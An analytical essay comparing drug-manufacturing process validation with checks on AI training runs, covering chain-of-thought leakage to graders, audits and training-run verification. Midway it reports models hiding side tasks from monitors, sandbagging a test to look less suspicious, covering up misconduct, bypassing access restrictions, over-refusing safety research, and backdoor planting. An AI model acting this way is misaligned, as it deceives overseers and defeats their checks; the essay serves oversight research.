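Inspectors did see the problem in time at Cutter Laboratories' plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee. In September 1972 Cutter stopped making some wound-washing solutions because repeat sterility tests were finding more and more contamination in its screw-cap bottles. FDA inspectors arrived in October and found that dirty drain water could flow back into the water that cooled the sterilised bottles. Cutter did not know how clean its cooling water was. Every fluid at the plant went through the same conditions, but Cutter kept making fluids in bottles with other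 closures because it believed they were safe.

Cutter had meanwhile changed how it sterilised one of those other products, a solution of sugar and salts. The new cycle of time, temperature and pressure, used from 13 September, put more strain on the bottle and its stopper, particularly when cold water hit the hot glass. In March 1973 the FDA discovered that nobody had proved the new cycle effective. There were also reports of cracked bottles, and investigators suspected that small amounts of cooling water were getting in through the cracks or around the stopper. Dirty cooling water is much more dangerous if the bottles can leak, so a proper study of the new cycle would have had to consider the water too.

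Inspectors returned in November and February, and both times told Cutter it was not controlling its water properly. At one point the FDA suggested that the firm stop production, but Cutter continued. The CDC received its first report of illness from a hospital on 23 February 1973, four months after the October inspection. Hospitals eventually reported four deaths and nine injuries associated with Cutter's fluids.

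The FDA then asked Cutter to recall everything the plant had made before 14 March. Cutter offered to recall only what it had made before 28 December, when it began testing its incoming water. The FDA refused, partly because Cutter had never decided what test result would count as a failure. Cutter agreed to the full recall on 5 April, closed the plant, and spent 18 months rebuilding and improving it.

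At Cutter, inspecting the process gave earlier warning than the hospitals did, but the FDA had no power to order a recall and had to negotiate one.

### Why twenty bottles are not enough

Even a well-placed sterility test can easily miss contamination. Suppose that 100 bottles in a batch of 10,000 are contaminated and a laboratory tests 20 bottles chosen at random. Each tested bottle has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean and the batch passes is about 0.99²⁰, or 82%.

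Testing more bottles helps, but the laboratory would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one, and the firm could not sell any of the opened bottles. If the firm may repeat a failed test and release the batch on a pass, the chance of stopping the batch falls from 18% to about 3%. When the FDA proposed new sterility rules for biological products in the Federal Register (2011), it therefore allowed only one repeat, and only if the firm's quality unit had conclusively traced the failure to a laboratory error or faulty test materials. Judge Wolin had already set a similar rule for Barr.

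The FDA explained in the same notice that a firm cannot demonstrate the absolute sterility of a lot without destroying everything in it. Manufacturers therefore rely mainly on validating the sterilisation process and use sterility tests as supporting evidence.

Process evidence can establish much lower contamination rates because heat kills microbes at a predictable pace. Suppose a bottle starts with 100 heat-resistant spores, and each minute at full temperature kills nine-tenths of those still alive. After eight minutes, an average of one spore per million bottles will survive. To confirm a rate that low by sampling, the firm would have to open about three million bottles. It can instead measure how many spores the bottles start with and how hot the coolest bottle in the autoclave gets. The calculation holds only if every bottle receives the full treatment and nothing gets in afterwards.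 At Abbott and Cutter, microbes apparently got in after sterilization, which a perfect autoclave would not have prevented.

The committee on large-volume fluids similarly wrote that the epidemics had "emphasized inadequacies in current methods of end product testing". It asked for better tests and for monitoring of the manufacturing process.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

The best-known process faults in AI training so far are those that let graders read a model's chain of thought. In their published accounts, none of the developers reports finding these faults by testing the finished model.

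In December 2025, Anthropic amended its system card (a developer's report on a model and its tests) for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Opus 4.6 came out two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model described the safety evaluation as the most comprehensive the company had attempted. The tests found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user, and that it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. But its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as that of Anthropic's best recent models.

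According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the card also disclosed the smaller of the company's two grading errors. The larger one was already present in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic disclosed it only in April 2026, in the risk update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic said there that the error affected about 8% of RL episodes, all of them involving computer use through a graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which are graders trained to predict which answer people would prefer.

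Anthropic does not know how much this changed Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. In runs with a long chain of thought, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic thinks it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which might explain the whole increase. The test can show that a model has become better at hiding things, but not whether a grader caused the improvement.

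### What OpenAI's investigation could and could not settle

OpenAI scanned its past training runs and found that graders had read the models' reasoning during some of the RL for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence that the damage was small. Besides comparing the graders' scores, OpenAI had measured how well an overseer could tell from the model's reasoning what it was doing. This "monitorability score" stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again without the error and got the same score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it deliberately graded the chain of thought in experiments, all but one of which involved more affected samples than any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI studied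 did not change much.

The reviewer wrote that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. It rules out a large, easily measured effect but could miss a narrow one. For example, if GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down each time, the model might have learned to stop mentioning them while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

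The review multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gives the result as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 attempts in a million. The printed figure would be correct if the grader had reacted in 1% of the affected attempts, a rate the review considers elsewhere. The difference matters because the review argues that even such a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may be more RL than almost any published experiment on this question has used. If the whole run came to ten trillion tokens, as the review guesses, the printed fraction would be 1.5 billion tokens and the correct one 150 million. The argument is weaker for rare admissions than the review suggests, but it still applies to a grader that reacts 1% of the time.

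A model that had learned not to mention its goals might still reveal its intentions when it tried to do something harmful, because it would need to plan the action. The reviewer therefore thinks the training weakened the evidence about whether the model is aligned more than it weakened an overseer's ability to catch the model attempting harm.

Preventing this fault would not guarantee readable reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage to graders as one of several threats. The others include deliberate pressure from monitors, models that reason without text, and having the same model write both the reasoning and the answer that earns the reward. The paper focuses on a further cause, rewards that do not match what the developer wanted.

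### The same arithmetic for training runs

An auditor can also use the calculation for contaminated bottles to work out how many grader inputs to read. The figures in the table apply if the sample is random and the auditor recognises the fault on sight.

| Share affected | Chance that 20 samples include one | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
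| 8% (the larger Anthropic error) | 81% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% (the bottles above) | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 0.2% | 1% | about 30,000 |

An AI developer has a large advantage over a drug maker because reading a transcript does not use it up. A program can check every grader input in a run, and OpenAI's scan of past runs shows that a developer can search for this fault even after training. The developer also knows which environment each attempt came from. If an environment's code always passes the reasoning to the grader, an auditor could probably find the faulty environments by checking one attempt from each, even those the run rarely used.

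Sampling in the wrong place misses faults in AI training, as it may have at Abbott. An auditor who read only programming tasks would have missed Anthropic's larger error, which was elsewhere. Similarly, Anthropic filters its training data for poisoning, but it says that reviewing the data is unlikely to help if someone tampers with a small part of it after the filters have run.

The finished model is much harder to sample than the training run, because a user can type almost anything into it. The *claude mythos preview system card* reports that Anthropic monitored how people used earlier versions of Mythos Preview for programming and found clear cover-ups, in which the model hid its own misconduct, in fewer than one in a million transcripts. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Even at a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about three million transcripts for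 a 95% chance of seeing one. The rate could be higher in settings where the model has more reason to hide something.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bottle of sugar solution, a model can behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and cites its own o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as examples.

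Reading the chain of thought does not fully solve this. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools for examining Mythos Preview's internal activity indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. In one capability test, it had several solutions that scored unfairly well and submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious.

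Anthropic tried to correct for test awareness by suppressing the internal activity linked to it and rerunning the tests. Mythos Preview then behaved somewhat worse, mostly by complying with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Although this is mildly reassuring, the company has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits. It puts more trust in monitoring how its own staff use the model, because that is real work. But ordinary work contains few of the strange or extreme situations that testers can invent.

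### A misaligned model that the audit missed

Anthropic has also tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. In the most recent exercise, the model put bugs into code, but only after someone had used it across several sessions with the same external memory file. The audit did not detect this behavior, but Anthropic's RL monitoring tools flagged the model's training data when Anthropic ran it through them.

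This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between testing a model and checking its training, and checking the training worked better. But it covers only one model, and Anthropic chose the behaviour because it would be hard to find in an audit. The company had not tried to disguise the training data in the same way, although a saboteur presumably would.

Audits had succeeded in Anthropic's previous exercises. In one, a human working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, without accusing either of the two harmless ones. An automated auditor working alone identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

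The results fit Anthropic's distinction between two types of misalignment. A coherently misaligned model has bad goals in most situations, so testers have many chances to notice. A model with context-dependent misalignment may behave well until it encounters a particular trigger. Another post by Redwood Research examines Anthropic's claim that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Even if that claim is right, it offers much less reassurance about misalignment that appears only under rare triggers.

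### Harmless data and harmful lessons

Checks on training also miss some problems. Anthropic ran a key part of its RL monitor on several datasets that researchers had already shown to make models broadly misaligned, and the monitor flagged all of them. But when Anthropic tested the monitor on reward hacks, the ones it missed tended to look like acceptable work. In one, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In others, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would score.

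Some training data causes trouble even though every example in it is harmless. Anthropic cites 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns a hidden trigger by generalising from its training data instead of copying examples of the trigger. Anthropic's own models have also refused too many requests to help with AI safety research, because an imbalance between existing safety datasets had taught them to refuse requests written in a certain style. A reviewer checking one example at a time would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic noticed the refusals and then traced them to the data.

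Both kinds of check failed to show how risky early versions of Mythos Preview were. These versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, such as getting around restrictions on their access. Anthropic's monitoring of training had picked up loosely similar behaviour, but the company could not tell how it would carry over to real use. As with Abbott's fluids, the worst problems came to light during use, when staff applied the model to their own work, rather than in the evaluation suite. Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally.

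### Which faults need a process check

Testing the finished model is enough for a capability such as hacking, provided the tester makes sure the model is trying. Release tests can also find bad behaviour that is reasonably common and that the model does not hide from testers.

Developers need to check the process when a fault damages the test itself. If a model has trained on the questions in an evaluation, a tester can sometimes write new ones. If graders could read the model's chain of thought, the tester has no such remedy, because nobody knows what the model would have written otherwise. The developer has to check what the graders received. Anthropic takes some care to avoid damaging its tests. It says it removes public alignment tests from its training data by searching for marker text placed in the files, and does not train against its monitors or audits.

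A process check is also needed for rare triggers that leave visible traces in the data or code, because a tester would have to guess the trigger, while someone reading the training data might see it. When the data looks harmless, as with the unbalanced safety datasets, developers still depend on testing the model and monitoring it in use.

Any substantial change to the process also deserves a check. Years of good results from Cutter's old cycle would have been no evidence about the new one. Similarly, Anthropic counted the good behaviour of its earlier models as some evidence about Mythos Preview, but gave it less weight than usual because the jump in capability was so large.

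A developer who finds a fault in the process does not yet know whether it harmed the model. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the fault and compare the two versions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant.

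## Whether a training run can be repeated

Repeating a training run can mean three things. It can mean producing bit-for-bit identical weights, producing different weights that behave in much the same way, or following the same written procedure and keeping a record of having done so, whatever the result.

Drug validation requires consistent behaviour and a consistent procedure, but not identical products. No two batches of tablets match particle for particle. In its 1987 guideline, the FDA asked firms to run a process enough times "to demonstrate reproducibility" and to measure how much successive runs varied. A process that varies within its specification is still valid. A training run that reproduced identical model weights would therefore exceed what drug regulators ask for, although it would help an auditor check a developer's records.

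### Why the weights come out different

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so they round after almost every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a demonstration program added the same eight numbers in different orders and got 102 different totals, although the numbers should add up to zero.

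Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits many of them among its cores. If each core adds its share as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, places this problem mainly in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight.

The order of addition can also depend on how busy the machine is. A server that generates text handles many requests together, and it adds numbers differently for a large group than for a small one. Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a model set to always pick the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Xin, Feng and colleagues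 (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a similar effect from splitting a model across a different number of GPUs.

In RL, these small differences feed back into training, because the model learns from text it has just written. One different word can change the rest of an attempt, then its score, and then the weights.

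RL also depends on timing. To keep their GPUs busy, many developers have some machines generate attempts while others update the model, so the data for one update can come from several earlier versions of the model (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). In the system described in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), even a single attempt may contain passages by several successive versions, because the weights change while the model is still writing. Outside tools make the timing less predictable. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (Hu, Huang and colleagues), the documentation for an RL program called verl, explains that tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so the model's requests arrive in an unpredictable order.

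Hardware failures and human decisions also make a run harder to repeat. If a run resumes on fewer GPUs after a failure, a conventional program for loading data will put the examples in a different order. Engineers may rewind a run to an earlier checkpoint, as K2's engineers did, and no software setting can ensure that they would choose the same one next time.

Rounding alone can change the outcome of a training run. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of small language models, fixed every random choice, but reruns of the same configuration still differed in loss by up to about 0.02 nats. In some unstable configurations, rounding could determine whether training stalled.

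### The price of exact repetition

Engineers can remove much of this variation by forcing sums into a fixed order, and doing so now slows computation much less than it did at first. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's first attempt took 55 seconds to generate text that standard software produced in 26, and an improved version took 42. That month LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that two separate RL runs on a model with 8 billion parameters gave identical curves. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of the LMSYS version at about 34% and calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem.

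By November 2026 Xin and colleagues had cut the slowdown from making text generation repeatable to between 4% and 17%. The repeatable modes built into standard software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Xin and colleagues also replayed RL attempts bit for bit with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and a complete RL step took at most 18% longer.

Progress on the backward pass has been slower. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed order could slow one important part of the pass by up to 37.9%. They narrowed the gap by rescheduling the work, which made the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster. Hu and colleagues estimate that full repeatability in verl reduces throughput by 10–30%. The reduction is far larger if the grader is itself a model, because the grader then has to handle one request at a time. They recommend full repeatability for debugging,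 testing and research, but not for production.

Developers have their own reasons to accept some of this burden. An engineer who can replay a run exactly can find out why the loss jumped. Exact arithmetic can also stabilise RL. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program and train on them with another, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, this mismatch made a standard run collapse, while the run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese company ByteDance, write that the industry is increasingly adopting repeatable training as standard practice.

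These methods generally assume the same type of hardware and the same software, but an inspector is unlikely to have a cluster like the developer's. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn describe a library of operations they wrote that gives identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. To achieve this, the library limits every machine to what the least capable one can do. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, for example, so the library makes every other machine do so too. Training with it on 48 GPUs was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software.

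### How much do reruns vary?

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In pre-training it usually determines the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers change the seed to find out how much of a result is luck.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, but they often got different questions right. Their answers agreed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and the loss jumped during training only in those two runs.

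Average scores tend to hide variation in individual skills. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained its baseline model with three random seeds, and the average score ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5. Scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, enough that the new method harmed grammar with one seed and helped it with another. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the researchers kept the data order fixed and changed only the initial weights.

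A small disturbance seems to be enough to produce most of this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss of a small model had a standard deviation of about 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. If the two effects had been independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Each figure comes from only five models, but the paper cites earlier work with the same implication. Fixing the seed while leaving the rounding uncontrolled may therefore reduce the variation less than one would hope.

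Fine-tuning results can vary more. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language tests. On the least stable test, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22). Changing only the seed could raise or lower a developer's result by that much.

There is less evidence about RL. Hu and colleagues warn that two runs with the same settings can produce different reward curves, but they don't measure how differently the finished models behave.

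It is also unclear how any of this applies to frontier models. In the studies of repeated runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention, the largest models have 7 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of the K2 flagship. Larger models may be more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. But these studies mostly measured loss, predictions and test scores. A regulator would also want to know whether one seed in fifty produces a model that deceives its overseers, which ten runs and a multiple-choice test cannot show.

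### What outsiders have repeated

Several groups publish enough for someone else to try repeating their training runs. The developers of the open model families OLMo, Marin and Pythia have released their data and recipes along with the weights. Donaghy and colleagues think that an outsider with enough computing power could use such a recipe to train a similar model, but not an identical one. They give no example of anyone doing so for OLMo or Marin.

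Outsiders have succeeded at smaller tasks. Donaghy and colleagues ran the published tests on a public OLMo checkpoint, without repeating the training, and got the published scores, in one case to the decimal place. The PolyPythias runs come closer to an independent repeat of training because they used Pythia's own code, data and settings, but the team included people who had worked on the original models.

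The Gensyn team also adapted OLMo 2's training recipe so that the model could calculate with less precise numbers. Although the team followed OLMo's advice on stability, the model's gradients (the values used to adjust its weights) slowly grew after about 116 billion tokens because Gensyn's own code was returning zeros in one part of the calculation. Drug makers have similar trouble when they move a validated process to a different factory.

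The team fixed this fault and one other before the run it released. Open-1B has 1.6 billion parameters and took 29.5 days to train. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart repeated some steps from the previous segment, and the team confirmed that the results matched exactly. Anyone can now download a checkpoint, replay a step on a home computer, and compare the result with the published one.

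Replaying a typical step at the speed of just one of the original 48 GPUs would take over 20 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. The volunteers would have to trust Gensyn's library, which is proprietary. The model is also weaker than OLMo's model of similar size, partly because the slow software left time to train on only a tenth as much data.

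### Three batches

Drug makers also had to decide how many repetitions were enough, and for years they settled on three. Gough (2012), in *Modern Approaches to Process Validation*, writes that European rules specified three consecutive batches, while FDA guidance never mentioned the number. The FDA has insisted that it never required three batches, but in its 1994 guide it told inspectors to expect at least three, so firms had good reason to treat three as the rule.

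Three successful batches are weak statistical evidence that a process is reliable. A process that fails 63% of the time still has a 0.37³, or 5%, chance of producing three good batches in a row. Three successes without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 63%, with 95% confidence. In general, after *n* successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

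| Successful runs, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The twenty to thirty batches that Judge Wolin recommended to Barr would lower the bound to between 10% and 14%. A firm would need 59 successes in a row to reach 5%. These figures hold only if the batches are independent, and three batches made in the same week from the same lot of powder are not.

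The PolyPythias results show the problem in real training runs. A developer who picked three of the ten largest models at random would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers.

A drug maker learns more from a batch than whether it passed. Three batches that all land in the middle of the permitted range are more reassuring than three that only just pass. The firm also knows from its development work which ingredients and settings matter. The FDA emphasized this knowledge in its 2011 guidance, which dropped the fixed number of batches. Gough wrote that this consigned three batches "to the dustbin of history". The FDA instead told each manufacturer to judge whether it understood its process well enough to justify selling the product.

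This change makes the comparison with AI more useful. No developer will train a flagship model three times, let alone 59. But if drug regulators no longer rely on counting batches, a developer with a single run might also be able to supply evidence other than repeated runs.

### When a run happens only once

Smaller training runs are the obvious place to start, and drug makers' small-scale studies of virus removal are a precedent. Firms can't put live virus through the factory, so they use a narrower version of the factory's purification column. They keep the height and flow speed the same so that the small column behaves like a slice of the large one, and they check that its output matches the large column's before they rely on the result.

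Small language models only partly predict how a large one will train. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations developed similarly at every size, but outlier runs appeared only at the largest size, so a developer who had tested only the four smaller ones would have had no warning of them. Small models can also make a process look worse than it is. At all four smaller sizes, accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000 of the 143,000-step training, but at the largest size it did not.

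A developer can instead repeat one stage at full size. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was 90% of the way through training and finished it three times, each time with different data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This takes much less compute than three full runs and is a sensible way to investigate a fault in a late stage. OpenAI did a similar rerun for one of its affected models. But the three versions shared the first 90% of their training, so the experiment didn't test whether that part would turn out the same way again.

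Even with exact arithmetic, a developer cannot reliably measure the effect of a fault by removing it and training once more. The two runs will differ from the point where the fault occurred, and some of the later differences will be due to chance. To separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the random seed, the developer needs several reruns with the fault and several without it.

Checks during the run cost even less. Open-1B's engineers wrote a rule in advance that the program should skip five steps if the gradients became too large. This happened twice in 80,957 steps. A developer with a rule like that can show that it followed the same procedure throughout, whereas K2's engineers had to use their judgement. But the steps of one run share the same code, data and seed, so 80,957 good steps can't be counted as 80,957 successful runs. Similarly, a chemist can't learn about the next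 batch by testing more tablets from this one.

### Proving that a run followed its record

An auditor may also want proof that the run happened as the developer claims. Most proposals involve replaying a sample of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves the checkpoint at the start of each short segment, the list of data used in it, and the weights at its end. The developer then publishes a hash of these files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. A random draw decides which segments to check only after the hash is published, so the developer can't prepare those segments specially. A verifier replays them and measures how far the results are from the recorded weights. *OVIG* (2026) applies a similar method to companies that train models for paying customers. The company is paid only if every sampled segment passes.

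Replaying a sample of segments works well against a developer who faked a large part of a run, but badly against a small change. If a developer tampered with one of a thousand segments and a verifier replays fifty at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor with a hidden trigger.

Rounding also means that an honest replay on different hardware won't match the original run exactly. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a developer could try to cheat while staying within that margin. Exact arithmetic removes the margin. It adds fairly little overhead if the verifier has the same hardware as the developer, and Open-1B's fivefold slowdown gives some idea of the overhead if not.

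A dishonest developer might also join segments from two different runs and present them as one run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that random replays would probably miss the join, and suggests running tests that need little compute on every segment. One such test checks whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly just saw, since models tend to do slightly better on recent examples. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this test and also proposes that chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights they hold. It estimated that such chips were one to five years away.

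RL is harder to verify than pre-training. Xin and colleagues can replay a model's answers exactly, but Hu and colleagues could not do so for attempts with several rounds of tool use. A verifier could accept the recorded attempts and replay only the changes to the weights, but this would not check whether the attempts and their scores were genuine.

None of this is ready for a regulator to use on a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies proof of training as still needing research and development. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that issues signed records of training jobs, but only for simple models that process images or tables.

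Even a perfect proof would show only that the training record is accurate. For example, if a verifier had replayed the training of Mythos Preview, the replay would have reproduced the grading error and the weights would still have matched.

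## Whether validation reduced drug quality failures

An accurate record of how a firm made a drug or trained a model is much more useful if following the recorded process improves the product. The evidence that it does is strongest for sterile drugs. Nobody seems to have measured how much validation improved ordinary tablets and capsules.

### Why there is no clean comparison

A good test would compare factories that differed only in whether they validated their processes. The FDA never created that comparison, because it extended validation gradually from the early 1970s and eventually expected it from every manufacturer. The 2003 literature review in Pharmaceutical Technology Europe found that nobody had systematically evaluated validation's advantages and disadvantages. A follow-up, *Using a Delphi Survey to Assess the Value of Pharmaceutical Process Validation* (2003), expressed doubt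 that "solid empirical measurements" could settle the matter.

A comparison of failure rates before and after validation would also reflect other changes. Factories bought better equipment. Penalties grew, which might make firms more careful even without validation. The follow-up mentions a multinational that paid $500 million for GMP violations. Laboratories acquired instruments that could find impurities older tests had missed, so recalls could rise even as drugs improved.

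More inspection is a weaker explanation, at least for American factories after 1980. The FDA's *Manufacturing Subcommittee of the Advisory Committee for Pharmaceutical Science* (2003), the transcript of a public meeting, records that routine inspections of domestic plants had fallen by almost two-thirds in about 20 years. The agency had moved some of its inspectors to checks made before a drug's approval. A statistician on the panel suggested that fewer inspections might be fine if manufacturing had improved. David Horowitz of the FDA agreed with the reasoning but implied that manufacturing had not improved nearly as fast as inspections had fallen. He was explaining why the agency had to use scarce inspectors better, so he had little reason to emphasize any improvement, but his assessment of manufacturing after 25 years under the 1978 rule was still unenthusiastic.

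Recent recall figures don't show whether validation reduced failures either. The FDA counted 912 recalled drug products in fiscal year 2022 and 674 in 2023, according to Lachman Consultants' *Interesting Facts from Fiscal Year 2023 Report* (2024). Five events accounted for 35% of the 2023 total. GMP Publishing's *FDA*, a summary of the agency's next report, gives 421 for 2024, the lowest figure in five years. GMP deficiencies caused 24% of those recalls, compared with 50% in the previous four years. Validation was compulsory throughout, so it can't explain this large drop. These totals also aren't comparable with the 608 recalls of 1965–75, which covered only large-volume fluids.

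Defect reports have similar problems. In fiscal year 2025, makers of approved drugs sent the FDA 4,059 initial alerts about quality problems, 4% more than the year before, according to the agency's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Alerts about contamination or lack of sterility fell by 20%, while those about labelling rose by 68%. The same report corrects the previous year's total from 3,515 to 3,904, an 11% revision that is much larger than the 4% rise. The alerts cover only problems that firms noticed and reported, so a more watchful firm can look worse.

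### What studies of inspections found

Inspections are easier to study than validation because the FDA keeps the results. *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used inspection data from plants around the world and found that plants' adherence to their quality routines tended to decay over time, and that inspections halted the decay. The University of Illinois News Bureau noted that the decay was widespread despite the industry's strict rules. A later study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by Emily Cuddy of Duke University, also found that plants complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection, according to RAPS's *FDA's lack of onsite inspections*.

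A validated process therefore doesn't stay under control by itself. But both studies measured whether plants followed the rules and didn't measure the quality of their drugs.

Inspection results also depend on the inspector. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed more than 14,000 FDA inspections of about 3,700 plants over 14 years. After controlling for differences between plants, technologies and FDA offices, they found that some of the 700 or so investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Training and experience explained part of the variation.

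This makes national comparisons hard to interpret. In fiscal year 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the United States ended in the worst of the FDA's three categories, compared with 8.0% in China. The gap may reflect which plants the agency visited and whom it sent, as well as how well the plants were run. Similarly, 18% of all inspections that year ended in the worst category, yet a year earlier 93% of sites had an acceptable result from their latest inspection (Claud and Schwartz, 2025, *Somewhere in Time*). Both figures can be right because the FDA more often inspects plants it considers risky.

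Macher and Nickerson also collected data from inside 42 plants owned by 19 manufacturers, covering 1999 to 2003. Pharmaceutical Manufacturing's *Analyze This!* (2006) reports that plants had fewer ruined batches if shop-floor staff made the day-to-day decisions. Plants also did better if everyone could use a central database and if people from other departments helped to deal with deviations. A merger had no effect at first, but two or three years later, when experienced employees had left and new procedures had arrived, the plant was much more likely to break FDA rules. One purpose of written procedures was to make a factory depend less on particular people, and this finding suggests that they had only partly succeeded.

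In the study, plants that measured their processes with new tools during production had worse results than other plants. Nickerson thought firms were probably adopting the tools to fix their most difficult processes, and warned that the analysis had not "touched causality". Simple comparisons could mislead about validation for the same reason. If firms put the most effort into validating their riskiest processes, those processes could fail more often than the rest even if validation helped.

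One recent study, *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, uses a statistical method designed to separate cause from association, but it concerns shortages rather than defects.

### The best evidence comes from sterile products

Validation has a clear physical basis for heat sterilisation, because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. Regulators trust this reasoning enough that in 2001 Europe adopted rules on parametric release, which let a firm release a sterilised product based on its process data, without the usual sterility test.

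In Europe, manufacturers of sterile products also adopted validation soon after it first appeared in guidelines, while makers of other drugs adopted it much more slowly, according to the review in Pharmaceutical Technology Europe.

No American maker of intravenous fluids appears to have caused an outbreak on the scale of Abbott's since the 1970s. Validation probably helped. But manufacturers also replaced many of their glass bottles with plastic bags, which removed the caps and cracks that had let microbes in, and hospitals became more careful with drips.

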